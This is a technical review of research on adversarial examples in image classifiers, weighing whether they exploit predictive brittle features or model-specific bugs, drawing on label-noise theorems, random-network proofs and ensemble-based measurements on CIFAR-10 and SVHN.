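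D_det can't exclude this possibility. All the cats in it are labeled "deer", so both the visible cat and the added cat pattern predict "deer" during training. Training therefore does little to make the network use a fainter deer pattern that predicts the same thing. Fixed targets are known to hide weak signals in this way. When Goh trained a linear classifier on ten robust features alone, it reached 23.5% accuracy with D_rand and only 6.8% with D_det. The control experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, which used perturbations from a robust model, gave a similar contrast. In both cases, the signal helped when the targets were random, but accuracy fell below chance when they were fixed.

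Random targets are therefore the cleaner check here. With them, cat patterns, whether natural or added, appear about equally often with every label and predict nothing. If the images labelled "deer" still contain a deer pattern, a model can learn it without cat patterns interfering. For ordinary PGD, D_det was the stricter test, because a good score on D_rand might have come from visible features. Here, a bad score on D_det might hide a useful feature that D_rand would reveal. Visible features can also leak into D_rand, but that could only raise the score, which makes a low score more convincing.

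Crawford and colleagues ran this check in 2026, using ResNet50 networks on CIFAR-10. They followed Nakkiran's method with one small change, applying the loss to the ensemble's averaged output instead of averaging the members' losses.

| Perturbations | Random targets | Fixed targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| PGD with ensemble term | 11.3% | 7.8% |

The 11.3% accuracy, barely above guessing, is the most important result in this dispute. If Nakkiran's perturbations worked by combining real target features with stronger features of the true class, a new network should have been able to learn the target features once the targets were random. If they worked through a genuine pattern that only the attacked model had happened to learn, a new network should have been able to learn that pattern too.

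The small excess over 10% is harder to interpret. A network that has learned nothing about the true classes may still respond to visible features arbitrarily, for instance by calling most ships "horse", and could score a point or so above or below chance by luck. The 7.8% for fixed targets is higher than Nakkiran's 2.5%, but Crawford and colleagues measured accuracy only on the true labels, so the difference could mean that some useful signal remained or just that their network learned the shifted labels less thoroughly.

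Even random targets can't prove that no useful signal is left. The pattern specific to the attacked model predicts nearly every label in the training set, so a new network might learn that pattern and neglect a weaker one. Crawford and colleagues warn that non-robust features may still leak into these perturbations and may be hard to remove completely. But ordinary PGD images also contain patterns specific to the attacked model, and networks still learn a great deal from them, so any useful signal left in Nakkiran's perturbations must be much weaker than the signal in PGD images.

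### The reply from the 2019 team

Engstrom and colleagues accepted that Nakkiran had made adversarial examples that were bugs in a realistic setting. They welcomed this result and his separate experiment on plain black and white images as demonstrating what earlier theoretical work had predicted. They saw no conflict with their thesis, because fixing bugs would leave the useful but brittle features in place.

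The linear example illustrates their point. If the attacked model's weight on x₂ is removed, the model has no bug left and uses only x₁. An attacker can now use the whole budget of 0.5 to lower x₁ from 0.3 to −0.2. The score becomes −0.8, and the model still answers "dog".

Engstrom and colleagues also argued that the experiment strengthens their account of transfer. In the 2019 comparison of five architectures, the architectures that learned more also showed more transfer. Nakkiran's dataset extends this pattern to a case with almost no learning and almost no transfer. When they added it to their plot, the new point fell on the existing trend line.

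The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ensemble term lowers both quantities by design. It directly prevents transfer, and it strengthens the features of the true class, which can reduce accuracy on D_det whether or not any target features remain. The random-target replication supports the link better, because strengthening the true class can't explain a low score there.

A perturbation may also transfer between models without teaching them anything, if it exploits a bug they share. Nakkiran's attack would miss such a bug, because its ensemble term cancels everything the models have in common, useful or not. *Robust Transferable Feature Extractors* (2022) reverses his method to build a defence. It generates perturbations that fool every member of an ensemble, on the grounds that these exploit features and ignore bugs. This reasoning holds only if the models don't share bugs.

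Researchers also disagree about how much feature information PGD perturbations carry. Nakkiran describes features as "leaking" into ordinary perturbations, as though they were a by-product. Engstrom and colleagues reply that if the leak were small, a network trained on D_det would rely mainly on the visible features and predict the shifted labels. Their network instead favoured the true labels by a wide margin.

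In Nakkiran's own PGD runs, the network also did better on the true labels after L2 attacks, but only by 33.2% to 27.3%. After L-infinity attacks, it did worse on the true labels, by 23.7% to 40.4%. Which kind of feature dominates evidently depends on the details of the attack. In every run, though, the network did far better on the true labels than it would have if the perturbations contained no useful signal, so "leak" seems to understate the effect.

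The counterexample also helped the 2019 team answer another critic, Eric Wallace, who contributed to the same Distill discussion. Wallace had shown that a network can learn to classify real images from other kinds of incorrectly labelled data, such as a model's own training errors. This suggested that the relabelled-dataset test might work by copying the attacked model. The labels in D_det record that model's predictions, and a new network trained on enough of them might reconstruct the model, whatever the perturbations contain.

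Nakkiran's images also carry the labels that the attacked model gives them in about 99% of cases, yet a network trained on them does not recover that model's ability to classify. With fixed targets, this could be because the new network learned an easier rule instead of copying the attacked model. Random targets remove that rule, but the accuracy was still only 11.3%.

### Existence and frequency

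Someone could accept this evidence and still maintain that adversarial examples are features. Useful brittle features exist, and standard attacks exploit them. Nakkiran found the bugs only after adding a term to the loss to find them, which suggests that they don't normally occur by themselves.

This argument is reasonable for pure bugs, but it overlooks mixtures. In the linear example, ordinary PGD lowered the attacked model's score by 2.5, of which 1.6 came from the useful value x₁ and 0.9 from the useless value x₂. More than a third of the effect therefore came from a bug, even with no special term in the loss. Yet the attack still transferred to the fresh model, and a new network could have learned something true about x₁ from it, which are the two usual signs of a feature. Nakkiran needed the extra term to separate the bug from the feature, but that doesn't show that the bug plays no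 part in an ordinary attack.

Nakkiran writes that bugs not only exist but are "abundant". His results support this in the sense that nearly every image he tried had a bug within the perturbation budget, since the attack succeeded on at least 98.6% of images. But the budgets were large. His L2 budget was five times the 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used, and bugs may be harder to find within a smaller one.

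An attack designed to find bugs also can't show how often an ordinary attack relies on them. Even if every image has a bug nearby, PGD might rarely use one, because it follows whichever direction lowers the loss fastest, and that direction may usually be a feature. Estimating how often PGD uses bugs requires examining the perturbations it produces when it hasn't been modified to avoid certain directions.

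## Vulnerable models trained on data without brittle features

Nakkiran needed a special attack to isolate bugs in CIFAR-10 networks, because photographs contain brittle features and ordinary attacks use them. Another approach is to train a network on data without brittle features. If the network is still easy to fool, the attacker must be exploiting something else. Nakkiran built such a dataset, called "adversarial squares".

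### Black squares and white squares

The task is to tell all-white images from all-black ones, each the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph. White is +1 and black is −1, and Nakkiran adds a separate random amount between −0.1 and +0.1 to each of an image's 3,072 values. He also makes 10% of the labels wrong.

A simple linear rule does this very robustly by adding up all the values and outputting "white" if the sum is positive. Every value in a white square is at least 0.9, so changing each one by less than 0.9 can't make any of them negative, and the sum stays positive. The same holds for black squares with the signs reversed. The rule's output doesn't match the wrong labels, but this is true with or without an attack.

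Nothing except brightness predicts the colour. The pixel noise has no connection with it, so a noise pattern that seems to predict labels in the training set does so by chance. Nakkiran concludes that the data have no non-robust features under any reasonable definition that depends only on the data. (The 2019 definition would still find some, because it accepts a blend of brightness and useless noise.)

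Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 squares for 20 epochs (passes through the training set), until it matched 99.9% of the training labels. Changing each value by 0.01, little more than one brightness step out of 255, was then enough to change its classification of almost every test image. The linear rule withstands changes 90 times as large. When he stopped training after one epoch instead, the network was robust.

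Both kinds of noise are essential. Without wrong labels, the network could fit every label using brightness alone. All white squares would be identical without pixel noise, so no network could classify some as white and others as black. With both, about 1,000 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, and a network with 99.9% training accuracy makes at most ten mistakes. It must therefore have memorised roughly 990 mislabelled squares, which it can distinguish from the others only by their pixel noise.

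### How memorising a wrong label makes a model fragile

Suppose an image is a single number, and white images lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The training set has 100 white images, spaced 0.002 apart from 0.901 to 1.099. Every tenth one, from 0.909 to 1.089, is mislabelled "black". The model has to give a score of +1 to the images labelled "white" and −1 to those labelled "black".

The score must drop from +1 at 0.907 to −1 at 0.909, then climb back to +1 at 0.911. Both changes have a steepness of 1,000, compared with 1 for the rule "score = x", which ignores the wrong labels.

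If the score is linear between these points, it is negative within 0.001 of each wrong label, so the model misclassifies 10% of new white images. The wrong labels are 0.02 apart, so every white image is within 0.01 of one, and an attacker with a budget of 0.01 can fool the model on all of them.

If each dip in the score is a tenth as wide, the model misclassifies only 1% of new white images, but the attacker still succeeds on more than 99%. Narrowing the dips therefore improves ordinary accuracy but barely affects robustness. Statisticians call overfitting "benign" when a model fits noisy training data perfectly and still predicts new data well. This example shows why such overfitting may not be benign when there is an attacker.

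This can't be the whole explanation for the squares, though. Because each image has 3,072 values, two white squares almost always differ by more than 0.19 in at least one of them. A typical test square is therefore about 0.19 away from the nearest wrongly labelled one, but changes of 0.01 were enough to make the ResNet18 misclassify squares.

A linear model shows how that can happen. Suppose its score starts as the average of all the values, about +1 for white squares and −1 for black ones. One white square has the label "black", so the model has to lower that square's score by 2. It can do this by changing each value's weight slightly, in proportion to the square's noise at that position. (Subtracting the average noise first keeps these changes from responding to overall brightness.) The absolute values of the changes add up to about 30.

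On a new square the noise is unrelated, so the contributions mostly cancel and the score typically moves by only about 0.04. The model therefore still classifies new squares correctly. But an attacker chooses the direction of every change, so they can move the score by about 30 times the change allowed per value. A change of about 0.035 per value now flips nearly any square. If the model memorises ten wrong labels in the same way, a change of about 0.011 is enough.

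This is only an illustration, since a ResNet18 is not linear and had far more to memorise. But it shows that an attacker can succeed by moving an input a short distance along the pattern the model uses to recognise a wrongly labelled image, without going all the way to that image.

### Theorems about fitting noisy labels

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, prove that label noise makes a model vulnerable whatever kind of model it is, provided that it fits the training labels perfectly. The theorem assumes the following:

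- There are K balls of radius ρ that together hold at least a fraction c₁ of the data, and each holds at least c₂/K.
- All the images within any one ball truly belong to the same class.
- The training set has m random examples, and chance flips each label independently with probability η.
- m is at least (K / (η·c₂)) · ln(K/δ).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, an attacker with a budget of 2ρ can fool every such classifier on at least a fraction c₁ of the data. This is because, with that many examples, every ball probably contains a wrongly labelled training image. Any other image in the ball is within 2ρ of it, so the attacker can change that image into the wrongly labelled one.

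The squares satisfy these assumptions with two balls of radius 0.1, one around pure white and one around pure black. Then K = 2 and c₁ = c₂ = 1, and with η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 the formula requires only 106 training images. Any model that fits 106 noisy squares perfectly is therefore almost certain to be vulnerable on every square at a budget of 0.2. This budget is much smaller than 0.9 but twenty times the 0.01 that Nakkiran observed.

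The adversarial example in this proof is the wrongly labelled training image itself, which every model that has fitted the same training set misclassifies. Label noise produces bugs in two of the senses defined earlier, because the perturbation carries no predictive signal and overfitting is the cause. These bugs need not be specific to one model, since two networks may memorise the same wrong labels.

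*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) removes the assumption about single-class balls. Let N be the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that cover every possible image. If m is at least (8N/η) · ln(2N/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits the noisy labels is vulnerable on at least a quarter of the data to an attacker with budget ρ. This holds for any data in a bounded region.

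For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem requires an N of about 10^784 training images at a budget of 0.2, yet networks show the effect with 50,000.

A better proof would not close this gap. Paleka and Sanyal describe data on a sphere in d dimensions for which a classifier can fit 1.01^d noisy labels, about 19 trillion when d is 3,072, and still resist attack almost everywhere. The classifier changes its answer only in a tiny region around each wrong label, and in high dimensions those regions are too far apart for an attacker to reach. Label noise alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a model trained on a realistic number of images will be fragile. Whether it is fragile depends on its inductive bias, which determines which of the many functions that fit the labels it learns.

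Paleka and Sanyal illustrate a harmful bias with data that lie on a line in a plane. The model fits each wrong label with a T-shaped region that has a narrow stem on the line and a broad head just above it. Few points on the line fall within the stems, but a small upward shift moves many of them into a head. The linear model of the squares behaves similarly, because it memorises an image through a pattern that new squares hardly contain but an attacker can easily add. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that networks with one hidden layer need only polynomially many noisy examples to become vulnerable, rather than exponentially many.

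*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) extends these results to regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. It proves that overfitting noise can make a model's error under attack grow without limit, even if the true function is robust and the model predicts well on ordinary inputs.

Peng and Yang (2026) prove in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* that no method that passes through, or very close to, noisy training points can achieve the best possible error under attack, unless the attack is extremely weak. In one simulation, they drew 80 noisy points from the curve x³ − x. A smoothing method that did not pass through the points had a median squared error of 0.072, which rose to 0.158 when an attacker could shift each input by up to 0.05. For a method that passed exactly through every point,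 the same attack raised the error from 0.093 to 0.827.

More data can make such methods worse, an effect Peng and Yang call the "curse of sample size". With more training points, an attacker is more likely to find a very noisy one nearby.

They also conclude that no network that fits its training data this closely can be optimally robust, whatever its architecture. In their analysis, the error under attack stops shrinking with more data once the attack's budget, the largest change it may make, reaches roughly n^(−1/d), for n training points in d dimensions. With 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, that is about 0.996 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the theorem tells us little about changes too small to see. As with the classification theorems, the explanation for the vulnerability of real image networks has to come from how they fit the noise.

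### Experiments with wrong labels

Sanyal and colleagues tested the mechanism on a dataset much like the squares. They took one picture of a handwritten 0 and one of a 1, made 4,000 training images by adding random pixel noise, and flipped some of the labels. They then attacked the trained networks with PGD at an L-infinity budget of 64/255.

The networks remained robust when the images had too little pixel noise for them to memorise the wrong labels, and became vulnerable when there was enough. At the highest level of pixel noise, the error on ordinary test images stayed close to zero for a range of label-noise rates, while the error under attack jumped. The networks learned the wrong labels late in training, and stopping before then left far fewer adversarial examples, as Nakkiran had found with the squares.

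On the full MNIST dataset, random labels also raised the error under attack much faster than the ordinary error. These experiments are good evidence that memorising wrong labels causes vulnerability, because Sanyal and colleagues changed the labels and observed the effect.

Adversarial training seems to work partly by limiting memorisation. When Sanyal and colleagues randomised 15% of MNIST's training labels, an ordinary network fitted every label, whereas an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997, 994 of them random. But about 9,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training images had random labels, so the adversarially trained network apparently still fitted most of the random labels.

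None of this shows that wrong labels explain much of the vulnerability of ordinary image networks. Sanyal and colleagues found mislabelled images in the standard versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, but say removing them isn't enough to make a network robust.

Paleka and Sanyal tested realistic labeling mistakes using CIFAR-10 labels from human annotators, about 9% of which were wrong. A ResNet34 that had fitted all of these labels was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. One trained with the same rate of random mistakes was less robust.

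The likely reason is that people mislabel unusual images, which have few others near them, so memorising a wrong label makes few other images vulnerable. Networks trained on the original labels are already easy to fool, so human labelling errors can account for only a small part of the problem on CIFAR-10. The squares show that this kind of bug can exist and be severe, but not that it is common in networks trained on photographs.

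### Does the dataset still matter?

Engstrom and colleagues also count the squares as evidence for their own view. Standard networks trained on squares are robust when there is no label noise or overfitting. This shows that using ResNets, the usual training algorithm, or too many parameters does not produce a fragile model on every dataset, so the data must play a part.

They are right about this, but the data are responsible for different reasons in the two cases. The data in the 2019 paper contained patterns that predict the labels of new images, whereas the squares are a sample in which some labels are wrong. Memorising those wrong labels teaches a network nothing that holds for new squares.

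The training procedure matters just as much. Training on the same 10,000 images with the same wrong labels produced a robust network after one epoch but a fragile one after twenty.

The choice of model can also affect robustness. Sanyal and colleagues construct a dataset of numbers close to integers, where the true label depends on certain binary digits of the nearest integer, and flip some of the labels. A classifier that can only use those digits cannot fit the wrong labels, and it is perfectly accurate and robust. A classifier built from intervals can fit all the wrong labels and still be perfectly accurate on new data, but then an attacker can fool it on at least 10% of the data with arbitrarily small changes.

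Training can also produce a fragile network when every label is correct, as happens with the clustered data of Frei and colleagues. A robust network exists for these data. It uses a separate neuron for each cluster, so near any input it responds only to that input's cluster. Gradient flow instead finds a network that is sensitive to all the clusters at once.

A linear rule that adds the cluster centres of one class and subtracts those of the other has the same weakness. With 100 clusters whose centres have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, an image at one centre is about 1.4 from the nearest centre of the opposite class. Moving it only 0.1 along the rule's combined direction brings it to the decision boundary.

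Frei and colleagues prove that the combined direction correctly predicts the label of nearly every new image. The attack therefore reverses a useful pattern, and a new network could learn from the perturbations. Because the perturbations carry this signal, the vulnerability is a bug only in the sense that training caused it.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, explain how training arrives at this solution. They prove that, when the starting weights are small, gradient descent makes each hidden neuron's weights approximately an average of cluster centres, as Min and Vidal had conjectured. They also prove that if the labels identify the cluster and not just the class, the network learns the clusters separately and becomes as robust as possible.

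Their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also found that finer labels improve robustness. Sanyal and colleagues had found the same on CIFAR-100, whose narrow classes belong to broader groups. A network trained on the narrow classes was harder to fool about an image's broad group than one trained directly on the broad groups.

### Networks that have never seen data

Untrained networks have adversarial examples mostly because of geometry, and neither brittle features nor wrong labels can explain them. Suppose an image with d values is scaled to have length √d, and a linear rule's weights form a random direction of length 1. When d is large, the image is almost at right angles to the weights, so its score is typically only about 1 in size. Moving the image by about 1 in the right direction, which is about 1/√d of its length, changes the sign of the score.

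*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* explains why one step is enough to fool a random network with one hidden layer. The output and the length of the gradient are both around 1, and the gradient hardly changes unless the image moves by a distance comparable to √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. A small step along the gradient can therefore change the network's answer. For ReLU networks, a single direction works for all inputs. That direction is a weighted sum of the network's random weights, so an independently drawn network would have an unrelated one. These bugs are therefore specific to one network and carry no signal about the correct label.

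Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extend the proof to any fixed number of layers, as long as no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest. They also show that random weights alone do not guarantee that a network has adversarial examples. If the number of layers grows fast enough with the size of the input, the network's output is almost constant, so an attacker cannot reach a different answer. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers a wider range of activation functions.

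All of these proofs concern fully connected networks, but most image classifiers are convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters across the whole image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proved that random convolutional networks also have adversarial examples, but the proof did not show how to find them and allowed larger changes to the input than necessary.

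*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that one gradient step finds an adversarial example with probability at least 95%, and that for typical images the change is again about 1/√d of the image's length. The proof requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, and layers that don't widen much from one to the next.

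An untrained network isn't accurate to begin with, so "adversarial example" here means only that a small change to the input flips the output. Frei and colleagues also object that trained networks don't have random weights, so these proofs can't explain why trained networks are vulnerable. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay almost linear after training. The result by Melamed and colleagues partly links random and trained networks, because the trained networks they study keep some of their random starting weights.

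## How often ordinary attacks find bugs

In January 2026, Crawford and colleagues estimated how often ordinary PGD relies on bugs when it fools a network trained on photographs. They measured how much each adversarial example affected other networks trained for the same task. On CIFAR-10, by their loosest criterion, about two thirds of successful perturbations look like bugs at a budget of 1/255, and almost none do at 8/255.

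### The ensemble shift score

The score uses the same idea as Nakkiran's attack, that other networks should respond to a change in a useful feature but hardly at all to a quirk of one network. Crawford and colleagues average the class probabilities that an ensemble gives. They compare the average for the original image, P, with the average for the perturbed image, Q, using the Jensen–Shannon distance:

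JS(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ P·log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q·log₂(Q/M) )

Here M is the midpoint (P + Q)/2, and each sum runs over the classes. The distance is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they have no class in common. The ensemble shift score is then

JS_Δ = JS(P, Q) / D

where D is the average distance between the ensemble's outputs for natural images of the source class and natural images of the target class. Dividing by D corrects for confidence, since a confident ensemble produces larger distances between any two classes. A score of 1 means that the perturbation moved the ensemble's output as far as replacing a real cat with a real dog would. A score near 0 means that the output hardly changed.

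Suppose there are only two classes, and the ensemble gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 for every natural cat and 0.01 for every natural dog. D is then 0.96. A perturbation to a cat image makes the attacked network output "dog" but lowers the ensemble's probability for "cat" only to 0.95. The midpoint M is (0.97, 0.03), the two sums are 0.0133 and 0.0083, and their average is 0.0108. The square root of that average is 0.104, and dividing by 0.96 gives a score of 0.11.

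Crawford and colleagues report how many adversarial examples score below 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. In the toy case, meeting these limits would require the ensemble's probability for "cat" to stay above about 0.988, 0.975 and 0.955 respectively. The limits are strict, because the ensemble would not change its answer until the score reached about 0.55, and a perturbation that completely fooled one of four members would already score 0.35.

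### Do separately trained networks learn the same features?

The score is a good guide only if networks from different random starts learn the same useful features. Ilyas and colleagues had relied on a similar idea to explain transfer.

Crawford and colleagues cite *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, in which Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues compared how pairs of networks divide up the space of images. They picked three CIFAR-10 images, took the plane through them, and recorded each network's predicted class at 2,500 points on it. Over 500 such planes, two ResNet-18s trained from different random starts agreed at about 84% of the points. Agreement was lower for two designs without convolutions, at 75% for vision transformers and 67% for MLP-Mixers. This is only indirect support, because the planes run between natural images, while an adversarial perturbation is a tiny step in a direction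 that usually leads to no natural image. Two networks could agree on the planes but differ in those directions.

BenShmuel (2022), in *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the adversarial directions themselves and found that those of two networks with independent random starts began to align within the first few training steps. This is better evidence that networks share weaknesses, but the alignment began before either network's accuracy had improved, so the shared directions were not necessarily useful features.

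Other work is evidence against the assumption. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020) found that ten ResNet-34s trained from different random starts used different parts of a picture to recognise a car. If the attacked network were the only one that had learned to use the headlights, a perturbation that altered the headlights would get a low score despite changing a real feature of cars.

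*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a more extreme case with handwritten digits. On ordinary digits, adversarial examples transferred between two accurate models more than 60% of the time. When artificial patterns were added to the digits, a linear and a quadratic model learned different features from the same images, and each was vulnerable to different small perturbations. So the assumption can fail, but this case compared two different kinds of model, not two random starts of the same model.

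Waseda and colleagues tested networks that were much more alike. Their attack pushes two networks towards two different, randomly chosen classes at once, and it succeeded on over 90% of CIFAR-10 images. In one version, both networks were ResNet-18s with the same starting weights. A new ResNet-18 trained on these images reached 50.1% accuracy on the ordinary test set with the first network's targets as labels, and 59.2% with the second's. The perturbations therefore contained learnable features of both classes. Waseda and colleagues conclude that the two networks used these features differently. But perhaps both networks responded about equally to both sets of features, and a bug in each pushed it towards its own target. The experiment can't rule this out, so it weakens the assumption without refuting it.

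Crawford and colleagues accept that the assumption will fail for some architectures and datasets, particularly where performance varies a lot between training runs.

### Results for standard networks

For CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues attacked a ResNet50 and used four more ResNet50s, trained the same way from different random starts, as the ensemble. They did the same with ResNet18s for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They used targeted PGD with an L-infinity budget, 100 steps, and a step size of one tenth of the budget. They scored only the examples that changed the attacked network's prediction.

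| Dataset | Budget | Accuracy under attack | Score below 0.01 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 51.4% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 32.3% | 39.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 10.4% | 14.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| SVHN | 3/255 | 47.7% | 0.4% | 22.3% | 34.7% |
| SVHN | 5/255 | 17.5% | 0.2% | 13.6% | 21.5% |
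| SVHN | 8/255 | 4.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 10.3% |
| SVHN | 16/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

The share of low scores falls as the budget grows, but its size depends on the cut-off, which is arbitrary. At 1/255 on CIFAR-10, anyone who counts scores below 0.10 as bugs will conclude that most successful attacks use them. With a cut-off of 0.01, fewer than a quarter do. The choice matters even more on SVHN, where the share at 3/255 is 34.7% with one cut-off and 0.4% with the other. Almost every SVHN perturbation moved the ensemble's output at least a little. (The 0.6% at 8/255 is out of line with the figures around it and may be a misprint.)

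The table gives shares of successful attacks, and at 1/255 most attacks fail. The CIFAR-10 network classifies 94.1% of unaltered test images correctly, so the attack at 1/255 overturns its answer on about 28% of the test set. Examples scoring below 0.10 make up about 18% of all test images. At 3/255 the attack overturns about 90%, and the low-scoring examples make up about 36%. The number of apparent bugs therefore doubles from 1/255 to 3/255, even though their share of successful attacks falls. At 5/255 the number drops to about 14% of test images.

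### Adversarially trained networks

Crawford and colleagues repeated the measurement on networks adversarially trained with a budget of 8/255, using ensemble members trained the same way.

| Dataset | Budget | Accuracy under attack | Score below 0.01 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 78.8% | 9.0% | 29.8% | 42.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 61.6% | 9.0% | 26.1% | 36.6% |
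| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 14.2% | 7.5% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32/255 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| SVHN | 5/255 | 82.1% | 0.6% | 5.2% | 14.2% |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 63.2% | 0.4% | 3.9% | 9.4% |
| SVHN | 16/255 | 15.9% | 0.6% | 3.8% | 7.0% |
| SVHN | 32/255 | 1.3% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.3% |

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 36.6% of successful attacks on the adversarially trained network score below 0.10, compared with 0.2% for the standard one. An attack with this budget is very strong against the standard network but weak against the adversarially trained one, and weak attacks produce more low scores on either network. The difference therefore doesn't mean that adversarial training creates bugs.

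A fairer comparison uses budgets at which the attacks succeed about equally often. On SVHN, a budget of 5/255 reduces the standard network to 17.5% accuracy, and 16/255 reduces the adversarially trained one to 15.9%. The shares scoring below 0.10 are then 21.5% for the standard network and 7.0% for the adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-10, the nearest match is 1/255 for the standard network and 8/255 for the adversarially trained one, with shares of 64.3% and 36.6%.

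After adversarial training, an attacker therefore needs a larger budget to exploit either kind of weakness, and bugs seem to become rarer relative to features. If anything, the scores understate this relative decline in bugs. Mądry and colleagues found that attacks transfer less well between adversarially trained networks than between ordinary ones. An ensemble of adversarially trained networks hardly responds to many small perturbations, whatever they contain, so it should produce more low scores.

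### Why the budget matters

Crawford and colleagues conclude that fooling a network through a bug often takes a smaller change than fooling it through a feature. To find the smallest change that works through features, they used an attack that follows the ensemble's gradient and checks whether the result fools the attacked network. Because the gradient comes from the other networks, the attack should exploit only what they share with the attacked one. For standard networks, the average change needed was 0.013 per pixel value on CIFAR-10 and 0.021 on SVHN, or about 3.3 and 5.4 brightness steps. For adversarially trained networks, it was 0.051 and 0.045, or about 13 and 11 steps.

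These figures fit the tables. A budget of one brightness step is too small to reach the features of most CIFAR-10 images, so a successful attack at that budget will often depend on something else. Five steps are enough for most images, and the share of low scores is much lower at that budget.

They also conclude that PGD tends to use features rather than bugs once the budget is large enough. They argue that this is because predictive features shape the loss most during training and so strongly influence the gradient. This is plausible, but there is a simpler reason why scores rise with the budget. PGD keeps lowering the loss for the target class after the network's answer changes, so a perturbation that began with a bug may pick up features as well.

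Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, saw a similar effect on ImageNet with two Inception v3 networks trained from different random starts. Raising the budget from 8 to 16 brightness steps increased the number of successful attacks on the first network by less than 1%, but increased the number that also fooled the second by more than 20%. The extra budget mostly produced changes that affected both networks.

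Nakkiran's attack found bugs for nearly every image at 8/255, so the 0.2% at that budget doesn't mean that bugs are absent there. An ordinary perturbation may combine a bug with enough feature change to move the ensemble, which would give it a high score. Crawford and colleagues expect perturbations to lie on a continuum, and a low score identifies only those that are almost purely bugs.

### When a real feature gets a low score

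A perturbation that slightly changes a feature every network uses can also score low. With two classes, a network's confidence depends on its lead, the gap between the two class scores. A lead of 4 for "cat" gives a probability of 98.2%, and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%. Suppose the attacked network has a lead of 4 on a photograph, and every member of the ensemble has a lead of 10. A perturbation weakens a cat feature that they all use equally, which lowers every lead by 4.1. The attacked network now classifies the photograph as "dog". The ensemble still has a lead of 5.9, which gives "cat" a probability of 99.7%, so the perturbation scores only about 0.035.

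This problem is worst at the smallest budget. At 1/255, the attack succeeds only on images where the attacked network was already close to changing its answer, and the other networks may not be close to changing theirs on the same images. So some of the 64.3% are probably features that the attack changed only slightly.

The result at 3/255 is much harder to explain this way. The attack succeeds on nearly every image, and on a typical image there is no reason to expect the attacked network to be closer to a mistake than the others. Yet 39.6% of the perturbations score below 0.10 and 14.3% below 0.01. This is the best evidence in the study that ordinary attacks often exploit something peculiar to the attacked network.

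Weaker attacks also shift the ensemble less even if PGD works the same way at every budget. In a linear model, for example, PGD mixes bugs and features in the same proportions whatever the budget. The falling share of low scores therefore doesn't by itself show that PGD switches from bugs to features.

Two older results show that a failure to transfer may mean little when a perturbation is barely large enough to fool the original network. Waseda and colleagues tried two attacks that search for the smallest change that fools a CIFAR-10 network. The resulting examples hardly transferred to other networks, or even to a copy of the same network from 20 epochs before the end of training, though the two versions must have shared most of their features. Mądry and colleagues followed the loss along an attack direction and found that a second network's loss tends to start rising soon after the first's,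 so a slightly larger perturbation would often affect both. The ensemble shift score is more reliable than a simple transfer test because it also registers partial shifts, but the example with the leads shows that it can still miss a shared feature.

### Four networks of one architecture

Even with larger movements, an ensemble of four can miss a feature that only some networks learn. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, attacked one VGG19 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested the adversarial examples on 100 others that differed only in their random starting weights. On average, an adversarial example produced the same wrong answer in 23 of the 100, but the number varied widely between photographs. Their attack stops close to the point where the first network changes its answer, which probably lowered the average.

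If an adversarial example fools exactly 23 of 100 networks, there is about a 35% chance that it fools none of four picked at random, and about a 6% chance that it fools none of ten. A small ensemble therefore can't reliably distinguish a quirk of one network from a genuine pattern that a minority of networks have learned.

Using a single architecture can cause the opposite mistake, because a bug shared by all ResNet50s will change the ensemble's predictions and look like a feature. Transfer to a different architecture can be much weaker. Waseda and colleagues fooled a ResNet-18 on 4,586 of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using targeted PGD with an L2 budget of 1.0. A VGG-16 still classified 3,910 of those 4,586 images (85%) correctly. An ensemble that included other architectures would probably have given lower scores, although some of the difference could come from real features that only ResNets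 learn.

Crawford and colleagues support the score mainly with examples from Nakkiran's method. A new network trained on these examples learns almost nothing from them, and random image changes usually undo them. But the method is designed to keep the ensemble's output from changing, and ordinary PGD examples that happen to score low might contain more useful signal. A more direct check would be to train a new network on only those low-scoring PGD examples, relabeled with their target classes.

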